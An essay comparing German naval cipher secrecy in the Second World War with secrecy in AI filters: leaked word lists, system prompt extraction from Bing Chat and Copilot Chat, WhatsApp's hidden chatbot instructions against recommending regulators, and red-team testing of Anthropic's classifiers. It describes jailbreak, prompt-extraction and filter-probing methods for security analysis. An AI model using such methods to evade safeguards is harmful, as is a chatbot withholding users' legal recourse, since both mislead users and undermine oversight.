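Emmerich's *Kriegsmarine Marinequadratkarte* explains how the grid worked. Two letters named a large square. AC, near the North Cape, measured 486 nautical miles on each side, though some squares close to land had irregular shapes. The navy divided each large square into nine, in three rows of three, and numbered them from 1 to 9. It divided the resulting squares the same way three more times. The sides shrank from 486 miles to 162, 54, 18 and finally 6, so four digits identified one of 6,561 small squares within a large one.

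Convoyweb's *The U-boat Positional Grid System* gives the example of the *Port Hunter*, recorded as sunk at DG 6397. The 6 is the middle-right square of DG, the 3 is the top-right square within that, the 9 is the bottom-right square within the 3, and the 7 is the bottom-left square within the 9. This is precise enough for one boat to look for another. Some commanders wanted more precision and added unofficial abbreviations, which U-boat Archive's *Navigation* lists, such as l.o.E. for the upper left-hand corner.

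Senders could also be less precise. In April 1944 one reported a convoy in "square 8237" and left out the letters, because headquarters already knew the general area. To name a larger area, the sender replaced the last digits with zeros, so CA 2700 meant the whole 54-mile square CA 27. The digits otherwise never included a zero.

### An address in place of a square

U-74's radio log suggests how the navy first disguised its positions. On 20 September 1941, four days after Dönitz mentioned the new measure in his diary, the boat reported on a convoy it had been following for two days. In U-boat Archive's translation, the message puts the start of the chase in square EF 9791, where Dönitz's log has AD 9781. The message also gives a later position, whose digits, 7827, match those in his log. One message is thin evidence, but operators were probably disguising only the letters. The differing third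 digit in the first position is probably a copying error.

The navy varied the details as the war went on. The US Navy report edited by Crypto Cellar Research describes a fuller version that disguised the digits as well. Headquarters told the boats which disguise to use by sending an order in the form of a name and address, for example "Sophie Eberhardt, Wilhelmstrasse 72". Each part was an instruction:

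| Part of the address | What the operator did |
|---|---|
| Sophie | Used letter table number 7 |
| Eberhardt | Wrote the names of the real squares across the top of the table's columns, in order |
| Wilhelmstrasse | Added the number to the first two digits only |
| 72 | Used 72 as the number to add |

The operator looked up such orders in a printed address book (*Adressbuch*). An outsider without the book could not tell which table Sophie meant or what to do with it. The operator did not have to look up the house number, 72, because it was the actual number.

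Suppose a boat wants to send the position DG 6397 under this order, and table 7 gives XO for DG. The operator adds 7 to 6, gets 13, drops the ten and writes 3. This assumes addition without carrying, as in the 1944 Short Signal Book. The operator then adds 2 to 3 and writes 5. The last two digits stay the same, so the disguised position is XO 3597, which still has to go through the Enigma with the rest of the message. The recipient looks up XO in the same table and subtracts 72 from 35 without borrowing to recover DG 6397.

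The unchanged 97 shows only which part of a 54-mile square the ship was in. Each large square contains 81 of these smaller squares, and the disguise hides both the large square and which of the 81 the ship was in.

### What the disguise was worth

Before the change, a captured Short Signal Book or a chart was enough to locate any position in a deciphered message. Afterwards, someone with the book could still turn a code group into "square XO", but needed to know which table and number were in force to locate the real position. Headquarters could change both by sending another address, without reprinting a chart or a codebook. Secrecy now depended less on a book that every boat carried and more on the kind of small, changeable key that Kerckhoffs recommended.

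The disguise still depended partly on printed tables and an address book, which the enemy could capture and which the navy replaced far less often than it could replace an order. When the Americans captured the submarine U-505 in June 1944, its address book was the April 1943 edition.

The key was also weak. Two digits allow only a hundred numbers, and a single known position is enough to find the right one. Suppose a steamer radios that a U-boat is attacking it in DG 6397, and the British then decipher a U-boat's report of a sinking in XO 3597. They subtract 63 from 35 without carrying and get 72. They can then subtract 72 to recover the digits of every other position sent under the same order.

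The letters would take the British longer to work out, because the match shows only that XO stands for DG. If the table was reciprocal, as the navy's similar tables for message headings were, they would also learn that DG stands for XO. They would need more matches for the other squares.

With enough messages, the British would not need a match. The real digits run from 1 to 9, so when the operator adds 7, the result can be any digit except 7. Likewise, the disguised second digit can never be 2. If boats were spread evenly over the squares, the other nine digits would all appear as the first digit after about 25 positions on average, and the missing one would be the key. In practice it would probably have taken longer, because U-boats tended to gather where the convoys were. Padding with zeros made things worse, because adding the key to a zero produced the missing digit.

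All this assumes an enemy who has already broken the Enigma, as the British had by the autumn of 1941. According to the Naval Submarine League, they had cut their time to 26 hours by October, which seems to be the general delay in reading U-boat messages. They could have read the words of a message before they could place its squares on a chart, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly they dealt with the disguise.

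The US Navy analysts called the system "simple, easy to use, and quite effective". Their praise deserves some weight because they rarely praised German ciphers (elsewhere they blame "boundless blind and arrogant conceit"). However, they give no figures to support it, and they were describing versions later than the one of September 1941.

A rescue off Brazil in August 1943 gives some idea of how much delay a more careful message could cause. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a US Navy history, describes how two U-boats tried to reach the crew of U-604, which an aircraft had crippled. On 1 August the commander of U-185 radioed a meeting point as a plain latitude and longitude, enciphered only on the Enigma. The Allies read it the same day. Three days later the B-Dienst told Dönitz of a report of a motionless U-boat very near that point.

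On 12 August headquarters told U-172 to propose a new meeting, using disguised squares and the officers' cipher. In this cipher an officer enciphered the message on separate settings before the radio operator enciphered it again. The Allies took eight days to read the proposal, by which time it was probably useless. But the extra encipherment could account for the whole delay, so the disguise may have contributed little. The Allies later sank U-185 on its way home, at a refuelling point whose location they had known three days in advance.

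### Shifting the old settings

The navy had a different remedy when it suspected that the enemy had its Enigma settings. The usual remedy in all navies was for ships to carry the next period's settings and bring them into force early. If that was impossible, the boats had to make new settings out of the old ones, which the Germans called the catchword procedure. Headquarters named a catchword, often a star or constellation, and sent a number or a word from which each boat could work out how to alter its printed settings.

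On 15 November 1943, for instance, Dönitz's headquarters put "Bellatrix 1336" into effect for the Atlantic U-boats. Their commanders already knew that 1336 stood for an angle of 13 degrees and 36 minutes. They looked up the logarithm of the angle's tangent, 9.38368, in their navigational tables and took the last three digits, 3, 6 and 8.

The printed order of the three moving rotors for that day was 7, 1, 4. Adding 3 to each gives 10, 4, 7, and because there were only eight rotors, 10 became 2. The commanders moved the setting rings on those rotors forward by 6 letters, which turned O, H, T into U, N, Z. They moved every plug connection forward by 8 letters, so a cable that should have joined B and F joined J and N instead.

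Other catchwords were ordinary German words used in place of a table. In September 1944 one order gave the word BOHNE ("bean"), whose letters are at places 2, 15, 8, 14 and 5 in the alphabet. The first number gave the shift for the rotors, the next three for the rings and the last for the plugs.

Either way, a boat could produce fresh settings in minutes without anyone having to deliver a sheet of paper to the middle of the Atlantic. The US Navy analysts had no objection to the principle, since a boat at sea with no reserve had nothing else to work from. They objected to how little the Germans altered. The codebreakers cared mainly about the order of the rotors and the plugs. One shift applied to all the rotors and another to all the plugs, which left 8 × 26 = 208 possible new keys for an enemy who held the old one. (The scanned copy of the report gives 2080.)

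By contrast, when the navy drew up completely new settings, there were about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations of rotor order and plugs. The analysts pointed out that a separate shift for each rotor, with a rule against using the same rotor twice, would have multiplied the 208 possibilities by 42, to 8,736. That is still far fewer than completely new settings allowed.

An enemy with the old settings would also need a shorter crib. Codebreakers needed fourteen letters of known text when the plugboard was unknown, but by the same reasoning, this enemy would need only about six to find both the shift and the starting position. The Germans constantly sent phrases of that length. Even the catchword orders, which were meant to restore security, could provide a crib, because regulations laid down the wording for each stage, from "the Catchword is being distributed" to "the Catchword is invalid".

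The figure of 208 applies to an enemy who holds the printed settings. The procedure was meant for this emergency, but gave only weak protection in it. It gave practically none against an enemy who had never seen the settings and worked them out by codebreaking. The Allies were mostly recovering each day's settings from cribs, and a shifted setting is no harder to recover this way than the original.

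The Germans also used the emergency measure too often. As their losses at sea mounted, they grew more afraid of treason, and the measure became routine. Each use gave the Americans another chance to study the method, and they learned from Bellatrix and its successor, Bellatrix alpha, how the navigational tables worked. When German headquarters introduced a new catchword, Venus, at the time of the Normandy landings, the Americans guessed that it used the tables too and broke the emergency key in under an hour. The capture of U-505 that month may have helped, since the boat carried two sets of the U-boat settings for June, but Crypto Cellar Research mentions only the guess about the tables.

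The navy economised in the same way when it set up ciphers for new areas. In several cases it shifted the settings of an existing area and gave the result a new name. Codebreakers who had the older settings then had to try only 8 rotor orders instead of 336. In 1945 the officials responsible for traffic between Tokyo and Berlin built a whole year's keys partly from old ones. When a replacement is derived from a leaked secret, an enemy who has the original needs to find only the change, even if the replacement has a new name.

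### Replacing the tables outright

A replacement that was not derived from its predecessor caused the British far more trouble. For the main naval cipher, they relied on a statistical method devised by Turing, which cut the possible rotor orders from 336 to between 3 and 60. Staff took two messages from the same day and slid one along the other, up to 25 places in either direction. The method only worked if the starting positions the operators had chosen for the two messages shared their first two letters. To find such pairs, the British needed the current tables for disguising message headings. Without the method, trying all 336 orders on one bombe would have taken almost a week, because a bombe could run only about 50 tests a day.

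At the end of November 1941 the Germans brought in new tables. Erskine writes that in early December Bletchley had to put all its bombes on the settings for a single day, 30 November. It had sixteen, four of them out of order. The codebreakers began to rebuild the tables, but could not use the statistical method again until January, after a captured set arrived from the German vessel *Geier*. A new indicator book came with the captured tables, so Turing did not have to reconstruct its 17,576 groups.

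The change kept the British from using their best method for about a month, until a capture solved the problem. New tables were no safer from capture than the old ones, but the British could not derive them by shifting the tables they already had.

### Keys made from facts about the crew

In early 1944 the Germans tried using secrets that they had never printed in any codebook, because Allied forces were turning up at too many U-boat meetings. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* counts 48 major meetings between September 1943 and March 1944, and at 21 of them the boats reported Allied forces. The Germans could attribute some of these encounters to the number of Allied patrols, but that explanation was less convincing in the empty southern Indian Ocean, where they lost two supply ships within about a month, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and then, on 12 March, the *Brake*. The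 commander of U-532, who had been refuelling from the *Brake*, told Dönitz that someone had presumably "systematically compromised" the supply arrangements.

Two days later headquarters cancelled a meeting between the supply submarine U-488 and three other boats, and said it would send the new position under the cover name "Maske" (mask). Only the four commanders would be able to read it, because the settings depended on the names of particular members of their crews. A similar message, "Schatten" (shadows), followed on 16 March for boats in the Indian Ocean.

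Crypto Cellar Research reproduces a message of this type to U-92, under the cover name "Glocke" (bell). The commander was to form a four-letter setting from these letters:

- the third letter of the first name of an officer's mother
- the second letter of the second watch officer's first name
- the second letter of the physician's surname
- the last letter of the third watch officer's surname

He then had to shift the plug connections in the officers' cipher by the first digit of a certain seaman's street address and destroy the message.

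This was a better defence against capture than a catchword, because a boarding party that took every book in the radio room still would not know the name of the officer's mother. An enemy who already had the officers' settings would have about 4.1 million possible keys to try (456,976 four-letter settings times nine possible first digits), roughly 20,000 times as many as with a catchword.

The real number was smaller because names are not random. The second letter of a German first name, for example, is often a vowel. More importantly, a machine could still have picked out the right key from about five letters of known text. The Germans had made the starting position hard for a spy or a prisoner to learn, but a codebreaker never expected to be told it. The plugs, which did most to protect the message from a codebreaker, were the old officers' plugs shifted by at most nine places.

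American analysts concluded at the time that the Germans were worried about captured settings, prisoners who talked, and enlisted men who knew too much. Prisoners had described the Bellatrix procedure accurately, but the Americans hadn't needed the information and were more worried that the Germans would hear of the interrogations.

The "Maske" meeting did not go smoothly either. By 30 March the Allies had sunk two U-boats from the refuelling party, U-801 and U-1059, in the area. The Allies may have been working from the order headquarters had cancelled, so the sinkings do not prove that they had read its replacement.

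Headquarters sent eight of these special settings in four weeks, until it had reached every U-boat at sea. They were meant to move the meetings and to distribute a new catchword, Bellatrix alpha, safely under a key that did not depend on the captured papers. The boats would use the catchword to work out how to keep shifting the old settings.

The individual ciphers that some U-boats received later in 1944 were harder to break. The Allies broke two of them in April 1945, and only because the Germans had also sent some of the same messages in the regular cipher. Each took as much work as a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic.

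## Hidden word lists and hidden instructions in AI systems

The German navy had to keep its codebooks on the boats that used them, where the British could capture them. Software companies have the same problem when part of a filter runs on their customers' machines.

### Filters on the user's machine

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, came with a list of 1,170 words. If one of them appeared in the programmer's text or in a suggestion, Copilot stopped making suggestions. GitHub had stored the words as hashes. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that is hard to turn back into the text. A program can hash each word it checks and compare the result with the stored hashes, so it doesn't need a readable list.

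In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, recovered the words from their hashes. Hashing protects a long random password, which nobody can guess, but it gives much less protection to a list of common words. Anyone who has the hashes can hash a dictionary and look for matches. An ordinary computer can try a million guesses in seconds, and the owner of the list cannot detect this.

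According to NYU's *Banned*, a short account of the research, the list contained offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare GitHub embarrassment rather than protect users.

Most of the people whose work the list interrupted probably had no wish to offend anyone. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion among users, one programmer reported that Copilot stopped at the words "gender" and "sex", and called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Another worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary data. Such people could at least learn from the recovered list what was wrong. The list was little help to anyone with worse intentions, since a programmer who wants an offensive word in a program can type it.

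In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos people stored in iCloud. Its image-matching function, NeuralHash, computes a hash from what a picture looks like, so a resized copy should get the same hash as the original. OSnews describes the purpose as checking for matches with known images without having the images or learning anything about other pictures.

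Later that month a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found the function in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system already in use, and published a reconstruction that anyone could run. Within hours someone else produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's reply that this was not the version it would use for the new system.

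Security specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, expected people to start making harmless pictures that the function would classify as forbidden, and thought Apple had not considered how an adversary might treat the whole system. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* called the collision unsurprising and said it changed very little.

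The second view seems right about the collision itself. The extracted function could compute the hash of any picture, but the list of forbidden hashes stayed hidden. Two pictures with the same hash do no harm unless that hash is on the list. Schneier's point is stronger against the plan as a whole, which would have depended heavily on keeping that list secret.

Kerckhoffs would have approved of a system that stayed safe when the function was public and only the list was secret. But the list, like a list of banned words, was not a key in his sense, because it had to match the images actually in circulation, so it could not be changed at will.

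### Instructions that a chatbot repeats

Developers call a chatbot's hidden instructions its system prompt. The model receives the prompt as text, which it can usually repeat. In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to print its system prompt. *Day 10｜Hidden Context Exposure* (chichi0513, 2026) reports that the prompt included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and an instruction not to tell users that name.

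Three months later Marvin von Hagen obtained the instructions of GitHub's Copilot Chat, which included a rule against revealing the rules. Willison (2023), in *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, advised developers to give up on such rules because they only make the eventual leak more embarrassing. Like all the other rules, a rule of this kind works only if the model follows it, so it is weakest against the people who are best at getting the model to break its rules.

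AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* describes how Apple's instructions turned up in the summer of 2024 in files in a test version of its Mac operating system. No one had to persuade a model to reveal them. One told the model not to hallucinate, or make things up. Another, which Willison (2024) reproduces, seems to have belonged to a safety filter for an image generator. It told a model to label each request safe or unsafe and to assign unsafe requests to one of twelve categories, including drugs, gore, hate and weapons.

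This last leak probably did Apple very little harm, even though it exposed the text of a safety filter. Anyone could have guessed that an image generator for the general public would refuse gore. The categories don't show how the model distinguishes, say, a kitchen knife from a weapon, because that depends on its training. A list of 1,170 specific words reveals far more about what a filter will and won't block.

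Some companies now publish material of this kind themselves. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chatbot, Claude. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released the code of the Copilot Chat client under an open licence in 2025, according to Willison (2025). Nothing suggests the leak two years earlier was the reason.

### WhatsApp's hidden notes

In October 2026 Dan Saltman, who writes for the privacy company Redact, found hidden instructions in some of WhatsApp's public help pages. The text never appeared on the screen, but a program reading the page would receive it. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that he and his colleagues then read all 545 pages that the help centre linked to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

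Most of the hidden notes were harmless, but two were not. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. For people who had lost either, one note told the AI to explain that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States, and not to recommend contacting any data protection regulator. The other note applied whenever a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It told the AI not to refer to privacy laws at all, even if the user raised them first, but allowed it to suggest consulting a lawyer.

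WhatsApp told the magazine *WIRED* that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had made them appear in the pages, and that it did not want its chatbots to give legal advice. The concern about legal advice reasonably explains the note about lawyers, since a chatbot can easily get the law wrong. It explains the other note less well, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users that they can complain to one.

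The note about regulators was an unusual secret-rule defence because it protected WhatsApp from complaints rather than the public from harm. It could affect only people who did not know about it, since a user who had read it would know exactly whom to contact.

Saltman found the notes on 8 October. The two objectionable ones were still there on the evening of 15 October, and all 102 blocks had gone by the early hours of 18 October. The removal therefore came seven to ten days after the discovery, but the notes had already been public for an unknown period before Saltman found them. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, asks how long that period was and who had read them. The notes are still not secret, because the Internet Archive has copies of the pages from before the change. WhatsApp said the fault was that the notes had appeared on the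 pages, so the chatbot may still be getting the same instructions by another route.

### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a standard list of risks in applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. It attributes the real danger to what the developer has put in the prompt or relied on it to do, rather than to the leak itself.

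In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's chatbot has an instruction limiting each customer to $5,000 in transactions a day. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer who learns of it may be able to get the chatbot to ignore it. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, the bank can publish it on its website, as many banks do. Prompts should not contain passwords for other systems, because anyone who gets the model to recite the prompt also gets the password.

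OWASP adds that keeping the exact wording secret achieves less than developers may hope, because attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and observing its behavior. The guidance is not entirely consistent. It advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret, but its examples of risk include the exposure of internal rules "that should be kept confidential". The sensible reading is that a company may prefer to keep its rules private, but should not be in danger if they get out.

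Its main remedy is to move enforcement out of the prompt and into separate systems, including independent checks on the model's output. This solves the problem for a spending limit, but for dangerous content it may only move the problem to the independent check, which could itself depend on secret rules.

OWASP renamed the risk "hidden context exposure" in its 2026 edition. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the risk now covers anything the user is not meant to see but an attacker can read back. The old title would not have fitted WhatsApp's notes well, because they were in web pages.

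### The text on Claude's character

A model can also reproduce instructions that are not in its prompt. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was experimenting with Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 when it began to produce fragments of what looked like an internal document. He eventually recovered a long text about the values and character that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Anthropic had used the text in training, not in the system prompt, and the model had evidently memorized much of it.

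Unlike a boarding party that carries a codebook out of a submarine, Weiss could not be sure that the text was real, because language models also invent plausible documents. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* describes the first fragments as hallucinations. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*. Her statement still left some doubt about whether every sentence was accurate.

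On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published the full document, which it calls a constitution, and gave up nearly all copyright in it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is over 35,000 tokens long, tokens being the short pieces of text that models process. That is roughly 26,000 words, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5.

Training determines how the model behaves, so the document is not a filter that users can disable by reading it. An outsider might still search it for arguments that would sway the model, which is one consideration in deciding whether to publish such material.

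### Rules that users infer from refusals

Users discovered from ChatGPT's behavior alone that it would not print certain names. Over a weekend in late 2024, they noticed that it broke off with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Others soon found that the names of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and those of Brian Hood and David Faber, caused the same error. According to 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer*, the error appeared even when people referred to the name very indirectly. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database explains that a fixed filter, separate from the model, was stopping the output before it reached the user.

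In a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the technology reporter Benj Edwards dates the filter to April 2023, after a defamation dispute over ChatGPT's false statements about Hood. If that is right, OpenAI ran the filter for more than a year and a half before it became widely known. The reasons for the other names are less certain. One guess was that "David Mayer" referred to a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant who sometimes used the same name. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on one conspiracy theory forum.

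OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" by the Monday, according to Techdirt, without giving a reason. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other names still produced errors. OpenAI could leave those names blocked because the filter does not depend much on secrecy. Someone who knows that Brian Hood's name is on the list still can't get ChatGPT to print it. The publicity did harm by drawing attention to people who may have asked for less of it, and the block was a nuisance to everyone else called David Mayer.

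Researchers can use the same kind of evidence systematically. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested which words Apple refused to engrave on its products in different regions. From earlier censorship research, it had hundreds of thousands of words that other companies blocked. It submitted these automatically to the engraving check in Apple's online store and recorded which ones failed. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) acknowledges that the method could not produce a complete list, because it could find only words in the test set.

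Some of the names Apple blocked seemed to come from a list also used to censor a Chinese company's products. Copying another company's list saves work, but it also means that an outsider who has obtained one list can make good guesses about what is on the next.

### China's keyword libraries

A Chinese national standard encourages companies to build word lists much larger than Copilot's. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Its main text requires them to use keywords, classifiers and other means to check what users type. If a model runs on the user's own device, the device must also check the model's answers with keyword libraries or similar technology, and update the libraries regularly when it is online.

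The figures are in an appendix on assessing compliance, which the standard marks "for reference". A provider's library should contain at least 10,000 keywords and be updated at least once a week. It should include at least 200 for each of eight risks in one group, such as inciting separatism or promoting violence, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500, so providers have to choose most of the words themselves. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's introduction to an English translation, doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

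The standard also guards against blocking too much, the usual problem with keyword lists. Providers should keep one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a list that blocked every mention of them would fail.

None of these rules makes it safe for a library to leak. A phone's owner has access to any library stored on it, as users had to Copilot's list, and scrambling the library would protect it about as little as it protected that list. The weekly update lets providers add new slang and new events, but next week's 10,000 words will be mostly the same as this week's.

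### How much a verdict gives away

Suppose a list of this size is on a company's servers, where nobody can copy it. A tester can only send text and see whether the filter blocks it. Each yes-or-no verdict gives the tester at most one bit of information, so ten verdicts can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists.

If the list holds 10,000 terms out of a million candidates, and the tester has no idea which, there are about 2 to the power 80,785 possible lists. The tester needs at least about 81,000 yes-or-no verdicts to recover the whole list, but testing the candidates one at a time takes about a million. Only one candidate in a hundred is on the list, so the answer is nearly always no, and each verdict gives only about 0.08 of a bit of information on average.

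At one test a second, 81,000 verdicts would take 22.5 hours, and a million would take nearly twelve days. A company can lengthen these times by limiting how many requests each customer may send, but not if the list is on the customer's own machine.

The minimum also assumes that every possible list is equally likely, but in practice the tester will know that some are more likely than others. Citizen Lab, for example, started with words that other censors had already blocked, and a list of terms about poisons will presumably include the names of well-known poisons. Such knowledge reduces the number of verdicts needed, as does any reply that gives more than a yes or no, such as an error message that includes the blocked word. A filter that silently passes text to human reviewers gives the sender no verdict, but it also doesn't stop the text at the time.

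A tester who has recovered one version of the list can keep up with changes using far fewer verdicts. If the company adds 100 terms in a week and removes none, the tester needs at least about 1,470 verdicts to find them, rather than 81,000. The German navy had the same problem when it shifted Enigma settings, because an enemy who had the original settings needed to find only the shift.

Most people who want to get past a filter, however, don't need the whole list. They want to know whether it contains one particular term, and with a plain word list, one test is enough to find out. A trained classifier's verdict reveals less about any one word, because the classifier scores the text as a whole. Limiting the number of requests doesn't stop someone from checking one term, because a single test looks like ordinary use. ChatGPT's users needed only a few failed replies to establish that it would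 not print "David Mayer". They didn't need to know how many other names were on the list.

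## Trained classifiers with undisclosed rules, weights or thresholds

The secrets in a trained classifier include the examples it learned from and the weights that training produced, since it contains no list of forbidden terms. Anthropic has described in some detail how it builds such filters for Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains the original version, which the company has since replaced, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains its successor.

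### From written rules to a score

The developers start with rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. This is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. The rules list kinds of text to block and kinds to allow. The rules on chemical weapons block help with acquiring, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemicals. They allow school chemistry, advice on storing household chemicals, the chemistry of cooking and dozens of other subjects. Without examples of permitted chemistry, the classifier refuses too many ordinary questions.

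A language model then writes requests that fall under each rule, with harmful and harmless answers. The developers use a model they trained to be helpful but not to refuse, since an ordinary chatbot would decline to write many of the examples. They translate and paraphrase the results, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They also add a large amount of harmless text, then train an existing language model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless.

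The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other scored the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and cut the answer off once the score passed the threshold. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the cut would have come too late in 117 cases, after something harmful had reached the user.

### How the original version did in tests

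Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 testers to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every question in a field. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in all, but because that estimate is uncertain, the researchers claim only "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports the testers submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. No tester got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across several reports.

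One apparently successful report resulted from a fault in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Keeping the classifier's weights secret would not have prevented this.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude, and a filter that refused everything would have done even better in the test. The developers therefore trained a less strict version that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons. They tested it automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from its training. It blocked more than 95 per cent of them, whereas Claude without the classifiers blocked 14 per cent. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computing required by 23.7 per cent.

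People spent thousands of hours trying to break one system, but the low refusal rate was measured on a different one. As of January 2025, no single version had yet been shown both to withstand determined attackers and to be usable for ordinary people.

### The 2026 successor

Later testers found that the 2025 design missed some harmful answers because the output classifier read them without the question, and some answers look innocent on their own. The developers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. It took 50% more compute to run, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. It can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

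In the final version, a probe does this initial screening. As a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each of these by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Claude computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

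Cunningham and colleagues compare the four versions. They count an attack as a high-risk find if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight test questions.

| Version | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk finds | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
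| Cheaper classifier in front | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe in front | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is plain, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. However, if it had been exactly as easy to defeat as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk finds on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. (This treats the attempts as independent, which is generous, since testers learn as they go.)

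Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version that first screens with a classifier that uses less compute, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

The final version refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a December 2025 trial. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 per cent reported in the original paper. But when they ran a 2025-style system themselves, it refused 0.073 per cent, so the redesign can account for only a small part of the difference.

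### What protection remains at each level of disclosure

A company can disclose a classifier's existence, the written rules behind it, its training examples, or its weights and threshold. Disclosing its existence reveals almost nothing, because users find out as soon as it refuses a request. Anthropic described the prototype's design to its testers, so the results already account for attackers who know the design.

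A company could keep users from noticing a filter only if the filter acted silently. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The model's system card, the developer's published account of its tests and safeguards, described measures to make it less effective at helping people build frontier language models. These measures "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, a forum discussion. Silence would have made the filter harder to study, but it would also have given legitimate researchers worse answers and no way of knowing why. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that the company changed its mind within two days. The revised text describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model and is now the same kind of safeguard as Fable's others.

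An attacker learns more from the written rules, but perhaps not much that is useful. Sharma and colleagues printed their rules on chemical weapons, though they left out other details of their method "to preserve system security". A reader learns, for instance, that the classifier should allow vague, general information about such weapons. If the developers chose the rules well, nothing the rules allow is dangerous, so publishing them does little harm. An attacker needs a request that the rules forbid but the classifier lets through, and the rules don't show where the training went wrong. With a word list, by contrast, the rules are the filter. The prototype's testers did best by rewording harmful questions to sound harmless, apparently without having seen its rules.

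The training examples would give better clues to where the classifier makes mistakes, such as in a language or on a type of request with few examples. With the whole collection, an outsider could train a similar classifier and study that instead. Gaps in the examples may matter less than one would expect, since the 2025 version for chemical weapons blocked nearly all attempts that used disguises missing from its training. But the developers chose those disguises because they were missing, and an attacker would keep looking for one that worked. Anthropic also has a reason to withhold the examples besides protecting the filter, because many of them are answers to questions about weapons, written by a model that does not refuse.

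An attacker with the weights and the threshold can run the classifier privately, without anyone counting the attempts. Testers of the final 2026 version made about 114 attempts an hour, all on Anthropic's systems, where the company could see them. Defences that developers have tested only against attackers who knew nothing about them have often done much worse against informed attackers. Anthropic's testers didn't have the weights, so its figures don't show how much protection would remain if the weights got out.

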